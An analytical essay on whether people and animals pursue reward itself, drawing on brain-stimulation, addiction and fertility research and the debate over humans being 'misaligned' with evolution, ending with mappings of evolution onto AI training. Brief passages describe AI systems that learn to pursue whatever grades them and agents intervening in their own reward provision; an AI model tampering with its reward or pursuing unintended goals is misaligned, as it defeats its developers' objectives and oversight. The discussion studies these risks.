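Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that electric current in parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir of James Olds (2024), the discovery came while he was giving a rat quarter-second shocks by hand in an open field. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

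*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports experiments in which rats could send electric current into their own brains by stepping on a pedal. A rat that got nothing for pressing pressed at most about five times an hour after the first hour. Rats with electrodes in the most effective places pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats trying to reach the current crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they tolerated more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would tolerate for a meal.

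Shard theory predicts the behaviour that makes these animals look like pure reward-seekers, because the current followed the pressing and would have strengthened it whatever the rat had wanted beforehand. Olds showed that the rats had learned to seek out the stimulation and were not just repeating their last movement. On four successive days, rats running a maze for stimulation took about 100, 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the day's first run, before they had received any current that day. The running times can't show whether they wanted the pedal or the feeling.

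In some experiments, rats starved when they had to choose between stimulation and food. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that the current overrides the need to eat. Its rats received stimulation continuously for up to six weeks, and after an initial loss they gained weight again. But they received the current whatever they did, so they never had to give up a meal for it. Olds's results are better evidence that the effect has limits. With an electrode in one part of the forebrain, a rat that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times in a whole day.

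Very few people have controlled such an electrode. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes a 1963 experiment in which Robert Heath's group at Tulane University put electrodes into eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to activate them. In 1972 Heath reported that another man, whose sexual orientation he was trying to change, stimulated himself more than a thousand times in one session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. According to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, Heath's patients with schizophrenia also felt pleasure from stimulation, but it did little for their illness. More recently, one of the two patients in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* laughed and said he could do this all day as current reached his amygdala.

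The most informative case is a woman whom Russell Portenoy and colleagues described in 1986. Surgeons had given her an electrode to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. She eventually used it all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to the stimulator, then demanded it back. A person who wanted only the reward signal would have had no reason to beg for limits, so she still had other values, though most of the time she didn't act on them. One patient with severe pain is weak evidence, but Turner's account predicts this pattern in someone who encounters such stimulation before she can judge what it will do to her.

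### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting something from liking it. *Can they Feel?* summarises the three components of reward that Berridge and Morten Kringelbach describe: liking is the pleasure itself, wanting is the motivation to get a reward, and learning supplies the associations and predictions. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine still make the facial movements that go with a pleasant taste when sugar touches their tongues, but they starve unless somebody feeds them.

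Wanting and liking also separate in people. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine in the brain, does not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. Dopamine surges caused by amphetamine correlate poorly with how much people say they like the drug, but they do affect how much more of it people say they want.

"People want reward" could mean that they seek pleasure, that dopamine draws them to certain things, or that they aim at the signal the brain learns from. Olds's press counts are evidence that current in the right part of the brain produces wanting, but they are only weak evidence that the rats enjoyed it. In addiction, wanting often seems to have become stronger than liking. Turner's pizza example concerns pleasure, and he says that he does not know how pleasure relates to the reward prediction error. Someone could therefore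 care a lot about pleasure without caring about the signal the brain learns from.

### Rats that turn down drugs

The pedal box offered little else worth doing, but Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, gave rats an alternative to cocaine. Eight times a day, each rat chose between a lever that sent cocaine into a vein and a lever that gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. 94% of the rats preferred the saccharin. The preference held when the researchers raised the cocaine dose sixfold and when they delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. It also appeared in rats that had spent three weeks taking cocaine for six hours a day. Over five years of such experiments, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, found that only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine.

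Cantin and colleagues also found that effort can be a misleading measure of preference. When every reward required three more presses than the one before, rats kept going about twice as far for cocaine as for sweet water. Given a choice between the two, most of the same rats took the water. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it makes rats more active. Other rats, which had a ten-minute pause after each reward, worked equally hard for both but also preferred the water when they had to choose. Brain stimulation may also make a rat more active, in which case Olds's press counts overstate how much his rats valued the stimulation.

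Company can also compete with drugs. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that rats opened a door to another rat more than 90% of the time when the alternative was a drug. Rats that researchers forced to give up methamphetamine pressed harder for it 15 and 45 days later than on the first day, but craving did not grow in rats that gave it up for company. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), the study behind that report, found that company protected rats less well if it came late or with a punishment. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a later cocaine experiment in which every rat chose company every time, with the same exception.

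Alcohol gave the opposite result. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* (Augier, Schwabl and colleagues, 2022), 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In a later experiment, rats that lived in groups still chose alcohol when it required sixteen times as many presses as company. Yet only about 15% of Wistar rats choose alcohol over saccharin. The preference seems to depend on the drug, the alternative and the rats.

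These experiments refute the idea that a drug acting directly on the reward system always beats every alternative. They do not show that rats want the things themselves rather than reward, because sweetness and company also produce reward. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that saccharin wins because it stimulates the sweet receptors more strongly than any food in the ancestral environment did, and so produces an abnormally large reward signal. If so, a rat that cared only about the signal would also choose saccharin. The same applies to company, because *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* reports that rats will work to reactivate the neurons that meeting young rats had activated.

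Most people who try addictive drugs do not become addicted either. In an American survey from the early 1990s, about 17% of people who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it at some point, as had about 23% of those who had used heroin. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that nearly everyone who becomes dependent on cocaine eventually stops being dependent, half of them within about five years. Half of those dependent on alcohol stop within about fourteen years, and half of those dependent on nicotine within about twenty-six. Surveys miss people who have died or are in prison, so the true recovery rates are probably lower. Recovery shows that drugs don't permanently control most people's choices. It is weaker evidence about what people care about in place of the drug, because someone who cared only about reward would also stop after losing a job and a marriage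 because of it.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. Unlike an electrode, the machine triggers reward through what seem to be ordinary events, so it is a better test of whether people want the friend or only the experience of having one.

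Researchers have since asked people, and the answers depend heavily on the wording.

| What people imagined | Share who chose the artificial experiences |
|---|---|
| Leaving real life for the machine (Dan Weijers, 2014) | 16% |
| Leaving real life for the machine (Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 2018) | 29% |
| Taking a pill that gives similar experiences (Hindriks and Douven) | 53% |
| Already being in the machine, with nothing known about real life (Felipe De Brigard, 2010) | 46% |
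| Already being in the machine, and a prisoner in real life (De Brigard) | 87% |
| Already being in the machine, and a rich artist in real life (De Brigard) | 50% |

Much of the refusal in Nozick's version evidently comes from reluctance to give up one's current life, since people who imagine they already live in the machine are much more willing to stay. Squeamishness about tanks and wires seems to explain some of the rest, because more people accept a pill. But about half still refused the pill, whereas nearly everyone should accept it if they cared only about the quality of their experiences. This fits the mixture of values Turner describes, some about the world and others about pleasure.

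These answers are about an imaginary scenario, though, and people may not answer the question they were asked. Imagining her partner replaced by a simulation upsets Anna now, even though she wouldn't notice the replacement once she was in the machine. If she takes this discomfort as a forecast of how life in the machine would feel, she will refuse to enter for the sake of her future experiences, but her refusal will look like a preference for reality.

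### Three accounts of what reward is in people

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that both trains the learner and defines success. De Font-Reaulx, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, asks what in a person could serve both purposes and compares three answers.

The first, nativism, identifies reward with innate signals such as those from food, sex and injury. These signals are simple enough to teach a brain. But if this reward is also what people want, then love and science are only means of obtaining it, and the best possible life consists of pressing a button that delivers it. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard compulsive scrolling on a phone as a disorder and can resist it on reflection. A nativist could answer that they resist because scrolling deprives them of larger rewards later.

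On the goal-based view, reward comes from achieving things that people have learned to want for their own sake, such as their children's happiness or a proof of a mathematical conjecture. This fits how people explain their own behavior, but it leads to a regress. If people learn their goals, the learning process needs a standard of success, and on this view that standard comes from goals.

In De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, people learn from innate signals, but the target of that learning is the hidden quantity the signals give evidence about, which he calls basic value. Similarly, the brain uses the image on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, and the estimate is about the tree's distance, not the retina.

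Temporal-difference learning makes the contrast exact. It uses the reward prediction error, δ, to correct the value of the state the learner has just left:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) and V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

De Font-Reaulx leaves out the discount factor γ and the learning rate α, which amounts to setting both to 1. If a mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1, δ is 1, and V(sound) rises from 0 to 1. On the nativist reading, V estimates future r, and r cannot be wrong, because it defines what is good for the mouse.

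Evidentialism keeps the arithmetic and replaces r with an observation o:

δ = o + γV(s′) − V(s).

The learner now wants V to estimate future basic value, u, which it never observes. The requirement that the signal be correct on average then becomes, for every step,

E[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the almond cake has a basic value of −0.5 for Anna because of its effect on her health. If the signal from tasting it were noisy but unbiased, say +1.5 half the time and −2.5 the other half, her estimate would settle around −0.5. But the sweetness gives her a signal of +1 every time. With α at 0.1 and no later consequences to count, her estimate after n cakes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after ten cakes and 0.99 after fifty, so it approaches +1 rather than −0.5. Under evidentialism, she can correct the estimate by reading the calories on the label, because they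 are also evidence about basic value. In the standard model, she could use the label to predict later rewards, but not to learn that the sweetness had misled her.

De Font-Reaulx argues that people who know where a manufactured signal comes from can discount it, as they discount an optical illusion, and therefore don't wirehead. But the analogy also counts against the argument, because two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, people who know what heroin does to the brain can still want it.

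*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* raises a more basic difficulty. It analyses an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. Such an agent can never rule out that the signal itself is the goal, because no observation would contradict that. The analysis was meant for AI systems, some of which learn to pursue whatever grades them, but the logic applies to any mind that treats reward as evidence. If Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that the signal is all that matters, and an electrode would produce a signal a hundred times stronger than a cake's, the electrode's expected value is that of five cakes. Evidentialism therefore works only if the mind starts out nearly certain that the signal is not the goal, or if there is a ceiling on how strong a signal can be.

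The nature of basic value is also unclear. De Font-Reaulx defines it only by its role in regulating motivation, and says that nothing in the world need correspond to it. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* similarly compares a person's values to a fictional character, whom we can know only through a page or a screen. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values can't consist only of their rewards or the expected value of their actions, because values also lie in how the person divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who never thinks of stealing a cake seems to value honesty, however highly they would have rated the theft if they had considered it.

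### Observations that could separate these accounts from shard theory

Shard theory shares with nativism the claim that people learn from innate signals, and with evidentialism the claim that those signals are not what people are trying to get. Unlike both, it posits no single quantity that the mind tries to maximise or estimate.

To compare the theory with nativism, an experimenter would have to remove a reward without changing the person's history of rewards. Suppose a harmless drug stopped Anna from getting any reward from her sister's company, and she knew this. If she chooses by predicting innate signals, she should cancel her visit unless it would bring her some other reward. If her history has made her sister's company matter to her directly, she should still go, at least at first. Turner's guess about pizza implies that most people would skip a meal under the same conditions, so the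 theory needs to specify in advance which values would persist under the drug.

The goal-based view predicts that reaching a brand-new goal will itself act as a reward. In support of this, Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and colleagues reported in 2022 that people can learn which choices to make from abstract pictures they had just been told to treat as goals. A shard theorist could reply that following instructions has brought people approval since childhood, so success at an instructed task already works as a conditioned reinforcer.

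Evidentialism makes a more distinctive prediction, that a feeling is weaker evidence of what someone values when something else explains it. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* draws this prediction from a closely related theory. A diner who feels disgust at a dish of ant larvae, and knows that any insect near his mouth disgusts him, can conclude that the disgust is little evidence about whether he values the dish, and partly override it. Simple reinforcement has no such step, because the strengthening or weakening has already happened.

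Food aversions suggest that people are bad at this. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein gave children an unfamiliar ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that causes nausea. When they were offered it again weeks later, about a fifth chose it, compared with around 70% of children in the comparison groups. Adults develop such aversions even when they know that the drugs made them sick. Dickinson likewise blamed the wine for making him sick that night in Sicily, but the watermelon still made him feel sick afterward. An evidentialist can say that people make the correction only on reflection, and that it doesn't change their first reaction. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who learn the true cause choose the food more often even though it still repels them.

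The accounts also differ on whether people weigh everything on one scale. De Font-Reaulx thinks that every motive tracks the same expected basic value. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain computes values in many choices, since it could learn directly what to do in each situation, and shard theory fits more easily with their view. Cantin and colleagues' rats seem to have had something like an exchange rate, though. They became indifferent between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin when the water required about eight times as many lever presses as the cocaine (two ways of measuring this gave 7.8 and 8.5). The ratio fell steadily as the saccharin was diluted, to about 1 at the lowest concentration.

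But the researchers measured these rates in only one kind of box. Suppose a rat had earned only cocaine in one room and only saccharin in another, then had to choose between them in each room, knowing that both were available and unchanged. If the rat compares estimates of a single quantity, the exchange rate should be the same in both rooms. If each reward has developed its own separate influences on the rat's choices, the rat should give up more saccharin for cocaine in the first room and more cocaine for saccharin in the second.

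## How far human behaviour has departed from fitness

Whether Anna follows forecasts of reward or cares directly about her sister and her cake, she isn't thinking about her genetic fitness. People could still leave nearly as many descendants as possible without thinking about their genes, just as they keep their body temperature steady without knowing what it is. A species can also multiply while most of its members have far fewer children than they could. There are therefore three separate questions: what people aim at, how close their behaviour comes to maximising fitness given their options, and whether the species has multiplied. People often answer one of them with evidence about another.

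### Counting grandchildren

Parents who have fewer children may end up with more grandchildren, because each child gets a larger share of limited food or money and may do better as a result. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found this trade-off in church records from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. Among landless families, each additional child added less to the mother's fitness, because a smaller share of the children in large families survived to have children. Landowning families showed no such loss. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that small modern families might also be adaptive, if the economic advantages they give children are large enough.

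In 1995 Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues used data from 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether small families maximise fitness. If they do, the men with the most grandchildren should be those with a moderate number of children, close to what men typically have. Instead, men with more children had more grandchildren. Children from large families got less education and earned less, but this did not reduce their own fertility enough to cancel their parents' advantage.

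Counting grandchildren might stop too early, since wealth could pay off in later generations. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. For each of the original people they calculated

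estimated fitness = Σ rᵢvᵢ,

where the sum runs over living descendants, rᵢ is the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and vᵢ is the number of further children that someone of the descendant's age, sex and family size would be expected to have. A thirty-year-old daughter who will probably have one more child adds 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. A two-year-old grandchild who will probably have 1.8 children adds 0.25 × 1.8, or 0.45. A son of seventy adds almost nothing, because his own children already represent him in the sum.

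Estimated fitness rose almost linearly with the number of children, without levelling off even in the largest families, for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. People in the study had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximised their number of descendants.

Small families did have advantages of another kind. People who grew up with at most one sibling had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university, especially if their parents were well off. Some of these advantages reached the parents' great-grandchildren. But coming from a small family did not make later descendants more likely to survive, marry or have children.

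These studies compare different people, so they can't show what would have happened if a particular couple had had more children. Couples with seven children may have been healthier than couples with one, or better at raising children, so the straight line probably exaggerates what a typical couple would gain from a larger family. But two children would do as well as four only if each of the four left half as many descendants as each of the two, and nothing in the Swedish data suggests a penalty that large.

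The two samples have other weaknesses. Kaplan's team called the Albuquerque men representative, but Goodman and colleagues call them an opportunistic sample. The Swedish sample comes from one hospital in a country with a generous welfare state. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests a reason for the shortage of such tests: behavioural ecologists saw low fertility and widespread childlessness, assumed that people in industrial countries did not maximise fitness, and studied them less. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* still presents both sides of the debate about whether investing heavily in a few children leads to more descendants.

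Estimated fitness also leaves out help to relatives. Anna's estimated fitness would be zero however much she did for her nieces. By Hamilton's rule, she could make up for having no children by helping her sister have more. But where families average fewer than two children, very few childless people can have helped their relatives have enough extra children to make up for having none.

### Why people want small families

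The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if a given year's birth rates applied throughout her life. The United Nations put the world's rate at about 2.2 in 2024, down from about 5 in the 1960s. A population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself in the long run, and more than half of all countries are now below that, including South Korea, where the rate was 0.75 in 2024.

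Contraception seems to explain the decline in fertility. If ancestral humans had a drive for sex, and sex usually led to children, there would have been little selection for a separate drive for family size. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists this hypothesis as "adaptive lag". Roughly half of all women of reproductive age now use some form of contraception, so many people have sex while avoiding pregnancy.

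However, the contraceptive pill can't explain why fertility began to fall, because it only arrived in 1960. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) dates the start of the decline to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and to the beginning of the nineteenth century in France. Couples then relied on methods such as withdrawal, abstinence and abortion, which take more determination than the pill, so they must have wanted fewer children before they had a convenient way to avoid them.

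Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, traces the limiting of families back much further. Foraging peoples have killed or abandoned newborns they could not support, and one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia recorded that 54 of 141 births ended this way. Sotala concludes that people never had children just because they wanted sex, but have always weighed children against other things, with results that depended on circumstances. This usefully corrects the story that the sex drive worked perfectly until the invention of the condom. But people may weigh these things less well than they once did, as the grandchildren studies suggest.

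Kaplan and colleagues attribute the change to two mechanisms that used to work together. Parents invest in a child's skills for as long as more investment seems worthwhile, and a woman's body adjusts her fertility to how well she eats and how long she breastfeeds. When all wealth was food, wealthier families were better fed and so had more children. Money has no such effect on ovulation. In an economy where another year of education nearly always raises a child's earnings, parents keep investing more in each child. To use invented numbers, parents with 100 units to spend can raise four children at 25 units each, but only two at 50. The parental drive has not changed, but raising a child's income no longer adds many grandchildren.

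This theory correctly predicts Goodman and colleagues' finding that small families help descendants reach a higher socioeconomic position without giving the family more descendants. Kaplan and colleagues admit that their tests are not definitive, partly because they did some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

Status may have lost some of its connection with fitness in a similar way. In 1993 Daniel Pérusse reported that high-status men in Quebec did not have more children than other men, but did have more sex, and with more partners. Pérusse estimated that they would have fathered considerably more children without contraception and monogamy. The drive for status apparently still led to more sex, as it had in the past, but contraception kept that from leading to more children.

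Status is still connected with fertility in some places, though the connection was never universal. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that wealthier people in small-scale societies often have more children, while results are mixed in populations that depend more on markets. Sweden is an exception to the usual pattern in rich countries. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that men in the lowest category of test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while men in the highest category had 0.14 more. In Goodman and colleagues' study, too, men from poorer backgrounds were more likely to be childless.

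Some families are smaller than the parents wanted. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people have fewer children than they hoped for because they wait until they have finished training and found a suitable partner, and their fertility declines in the meantime. In European surveys, the average ideal is still a little over two children. If Anna's sister wanted three children but had one because she started at thirty-nine, her behaviour would depart from fitness for a different reason from Anna's, since she wanted more children but miscalculated or had bad luck.

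Sotala cites a Michigan survey in which about 22% of adults neither had children nor wanted any, and infers that the remaining 78% have or want them. That figure is too high, because the remainder includes undecided people. Still, most adults want children, and this desire keeps human behaviour closer to fitness than a drive for sex alone would.

### Sperm donors and ultra-processed food

A man who wanted to spread his genes would find a sperm bank very attractive. In Britain, up to ten families can have children using one donor's sperm. If each family had 1.5 children on average, he would have fifteen in return for some medical tests and a few months of clinic visits, and other people would raise them. Yet clinics have to advertise for donors and pay their expenses.

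Some of the shortage of sperm donors comes from the clinics' standards. Allan Pacey and colleagues followed 11,712 men who applied to a large sperm bank in Denmark and the United States in 2018 and 2019. Fewer than 4% became donors. But more than half withdrew, stopped replying or missed an appointment, which is hard to explain if they cared greatly about having more genetic children.

Men who donate sperm mostly say they want to help childless couples or earn money, according to a 2013 review by Uschi Van den Broeck and colleagues. Some also mention passing on their genes. A few seem to pursue that goal energetically, including one man whom a Dutch court ordered to stop donating in 2023 after he had fathered at least 550 children. Even they may want many children rather than high inclusive fitness. Someone who aimed at inclusive fitness would give up one child of their own for three extra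 nieces or nephews, and hardly anyone thinks about family that way.

Sperm banks are too recent for selection to have produced a desire to donate to them. A man who understood genetics and cared about fitness would donate even without such a desire, so the shortage of donors is good evidence that most men do not aim at fitness.

Food has changed almost as quickly. In a 2019 study by Kevin Hall and colleagues, 20 adults lived in a clinic for four weeks and ate as much as they liked. For two weeks their meals were ultra-processed, made largely from industrial ingredients, and for the other two they were not. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg, then lost as much on the other diet. In a 2025 British trial by Samuel Dicken and colleagues, 55 people spent eight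 weeks on each kind of diet, both of which met official healthy-eating guidelines. They lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

These trials are strong evidence that modern food can lead people to eat more than they need. They are much weaker evidence about fitness, because they didn't measure how many children people had. Overeating often does its worst damage after people have finished having children. A study of women in the American town of Framingham found that heavier women had slightly more children. Anna's taste for cake may therefore harm her health but have almost no effect on how many copies of her genes she passes on.

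### Population growth as a measure of success

In 2023 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, responded to AI researchers who use human contraception as a warning about how training can go wrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argued that they overlook the obvious fact that there are eight billion people. Cannell estimated that humans are more than ten thousand times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. If evolution can be said to have an objective, something like the number of copies of human genes, then humans have done very well by it.

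Cannell restated the argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with a writer called TekhneMakre. For about ten thousand years, Cannell argues, people have reshaped the world according to what their brains pursue, and the result has been very successful in evolutionary terms. Any difference between what brains pursue and evolutionary success therefore can't have mattered much. Cannell considers it irrelevant that many individuals have no children, since that happens in every species and selection depends on it.

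TekhneMakre replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whether or not the population grows. To illustrate TekhneMakre's example with invented numbers, suppose carriers of a gene always have 10% more surviving offspring than non-carriers, but the gene harms everyone as it spreads. When it is rare, carriers average 1.32 offspring per parent and non-carriers 1.20. The gene keeps spreading until everyone has it, by which point the average is 0.88 and the population is shrinking by 12% a generation. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and would remove populations in which this happened. It sometimes does remove them, but most biologists would agree with TekhneMakre that selection among individuals within a population usually has far more influence.

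The more important disagreement is over whether it matters that people knowingly pass up chances to reproduce. TekhneMakre pointed out that many people deliberately avoid pregnancy although they could raise children, that few men are eager to donate sperm, and that a world populated entirely by copies of oneself seems repulsive rather than ideal. Cannell replied that the reason for having no children makes no difference to selection, so a brain's decision not to reproduce is equivalent to the failure of any other organ.

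That is true of selection, but it doesn't address TekhneMakre's point about people. An infertile man who wants a family and a fertile man who has had a vasectomy may leave equally few descendants, but only the second is evidence that people want something other than descendants. Population growth doesn't show how close people come to having as many descendants as they could, either. If every couple could raise six children but raises four, the population doubles each generation even though every couple raises a third fewer children than it could.

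TekhneMakre also objected that people developed technology for their own reasons, and that technology increases the population as a side effect. The last two centuries support this. The population grew from about one billion to eight billion mainly because fewer children died, while the number of births per woman fell. People wanted clean water and healthy children, and they got more surviving descendants as well. Cannell is partly right, because keeping children alive is a large part of fitness, and human drives have served it extremely well. But with fertility now close to replacement worldwide, this source of growth is running out. Cannell regards predictions of decline as speculation and wants to judge by the record so far, though that record already includes the fall in births per woman.

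### Whether selection has a goal

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose work Cannell was criticising, defends a narrower claim, that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and often trade it off against other things. Soares imagines an offer to replace people's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that does everything the enjoyment did for their ancestors, only better. Most people would refuse. They would also still love their children if the children somehow exchanged their genes for silicon. Soares also imagines an offer to kill someone and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible, which a fitness maximiser would accept at once.

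Soares raises the objection that perhaps no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, since selection would probably have produced any such change already. If so, human drives might be close to the best available design, at least in the ancestral environment. But a well-designed set of drives can still aim at scenery, children and survival rather than fitness itself. The thought experiments make a strong case about what people aim at, and that case doesn't depend on how many descendants anyone has.

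Sotala objects to the other half of the comparison, the idea that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Suppose someone breeds moths for a light colour. There are 100 moths, and 60% of their colour alleles (gene variants) are for lightness. The breeder lets all 36 of the lightest moths, 36 of the 48 intermediate ones and 8 of the 16 darkest reproduce. Each of these moths contributes 100 gametes, the cells that carry one colour allele to an offspring. The gametes then contain the following numbers of each allele:

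| Allele | Copies before | Copies after | Fitness | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 120 | 5,400 | 45 | 60% | 67.5% |
| Dark | 80 | 2,600 | 32.5 | 40% | 32.5% |

The light allele has higher fitness because the breeder prefers light moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Sotala thinks the same holds in nature, where birds and soot take the breeder's place. Selection favoured dark moths in polluted English cities and light ones again after the air became cleaner. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time, and the favoured traits keep changing. *concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) similarly argues that four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, can each be understood as measuring the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without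 mentioning fitness.

On Sotala's account, selection favoured a mixture of desires, including those for sex, children, status and art, and people today still have them. On this view, a childless artist still acts on desires that selection favoured, but weighs them differently.

A commenter answered that moth colours in nature do not change at random. Dark moths spread in sooty cities *because* they survived and reproduced better there, and light moths spread later for the same reason. A breeder chooses which colour reproduces, whereas in nature differences in reproduction determine which colour spreads. This seems right, because reproductive success explains the whole series of changes and a list of favoured colours doesn't. Some biologists go further and call inclusive fitness the "design objective" of social behaviour. *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts this as an approximation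 that works when selection is weak and the effects of individuals on one another's reproduction simply add up.

During the dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre stopped saying that humans are "misaligned" with evolution. TekhneMakre had come to think that an agent can only be misaligned with something that has goals, and that evolution has no utility function in that sense because it does not plan or prefer one distant future to another. TekhneMakre proposed "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. Cannell still held that any process that pushes consistently in one direction has a utility function, which is whatever increases in that direction. Soares agrees with TekhneMakre that evolution can't want anything.

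We can measure the gap between fitness and reward without supposing that evolution intended anything. Since evolution has no intentions, the gap does not imply that people who use contraception are disobeying or betraying anyone.

### Whether selection is closing the gap

If people differ genetically in how many children they have, the genes of those who have more will spread. In 2014, Brendan Zietsch and colleagues published a study of 16,268 Swedish twins born in the same years as Goodman and colleagues' sample. They estimated that the number of children was 24% heritable and the number of grandchildren 16%. The same genetic differences influenced both, so genes for having more children did not lead to fewer grandchildren.

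The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how fast fertility could rise:

R = h²S.

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in one generation, h² is the heritability, and S is how far the average for parents exceeds the population average when each parent is counted once per child. For family size, S is the variance divided by the mean. If the variance and mean are both 2, a randomly chosen child comes from a family of three on average, so S is 1. With a heritability of 24%, fertility would then rise by 0.24 children per generation. If S stayed at 1, a population averaging 1.5 children would return to 2.1 in two and a half generations, or about 75 years. In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues used DNA to estimate a heritability of only about 10%, at which the same rise would take six generations.

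This calculation assumes that nothing else changes. South Korea's fertility fell from about 6 in 1960 to 0.75 in 2024. That fall is about eleven times the genetic change the equation predicts over two generations with a heritability of 24%. Tropf and colleagues found in 2017 that the genes associated with fertility differ considerably between countries and generations. A gene that leads to large families in one society may have no effect in another, so the effects of selection can't accumulate steadily in one direction.

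Researchers have nevertheless detected selection in progress. Goodman and colleagues note that studies consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that the average polygenic score for education fell very slowly, by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, because people with high scores had fewer children and had them later. *Current global status of male reproductive health*, however, raises the possibility that smaller families and assisted conception allow genes for poor fertility to persist.

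One commenter on Cannell's post expected groups with low fertility to disappear and people to evolve a stronger love of having children. Another thought customs and beliefs would change too fast for genes to keep up. The Amish, whose population doubles roughly every twenty years, show how quickly a high-fertility culture can grow, but only if its children stay.

There is less evidence about how much people want children than about how many they have. The closest evidence comes from Joseph Rodgers and colleagues, who asked Danish twins born in the 1950s how old they were when they first tried to have a child. Genes had more influence on this decision than on family size, especially in women. Trying early may reflect a strong wish for children, but it may also reflect an early marriage or little interest in further education. Selection would favour carelessness with contraception as readily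 as any of these.

Even if a stronger desire for children spread, people would still not be aiming at fitness. Couples can already satisfy that desire by adopting or by using donated eggs or sperm, even though at least one partner then doesn't pass on their genes.

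## Which part of AI training resembles evolution

Many AI safety researchers treat the gap between human drives and genetic fitness as a warning about AI. Natural selection favoured fitness for millions of years, yet it produced people who use contraception. Similarly, a company that trains an AI to do one thing may get a system that pursues another. How far the warning applies depends on which part of AI development corresponds to evolution.

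### Three mappings

Some researchers compare evolution to gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights in training. Others compare it to engineers choosing a network's architecture and reward function, so that a human lifetime corresponds to the training run. Some compare it to AI research as a whole, in which developers keep the methods that work and drop the rest.

| In humans | Evolution as gradient descent | Evolution as the engineers' choices | Evolution as AI research |
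|---|---|---|---|
| Genome | The network's weights | Architecture, learning algorithm and reward function | Methods, code and data handed on from older systems to newer ones |
| Fitness | The training objective | What the engineers want | Whatever makes developers keep a method |
| Reward circuitry | Nothing separate from the weights | The reward function | The reward functions that developers settle on |
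| A lifetime of learning | Use of the finished system | The training run | One training run among many |
| Learned values | Goals the system pursues in use | Goals the system acquires in training | Goals that successive systems acquire |

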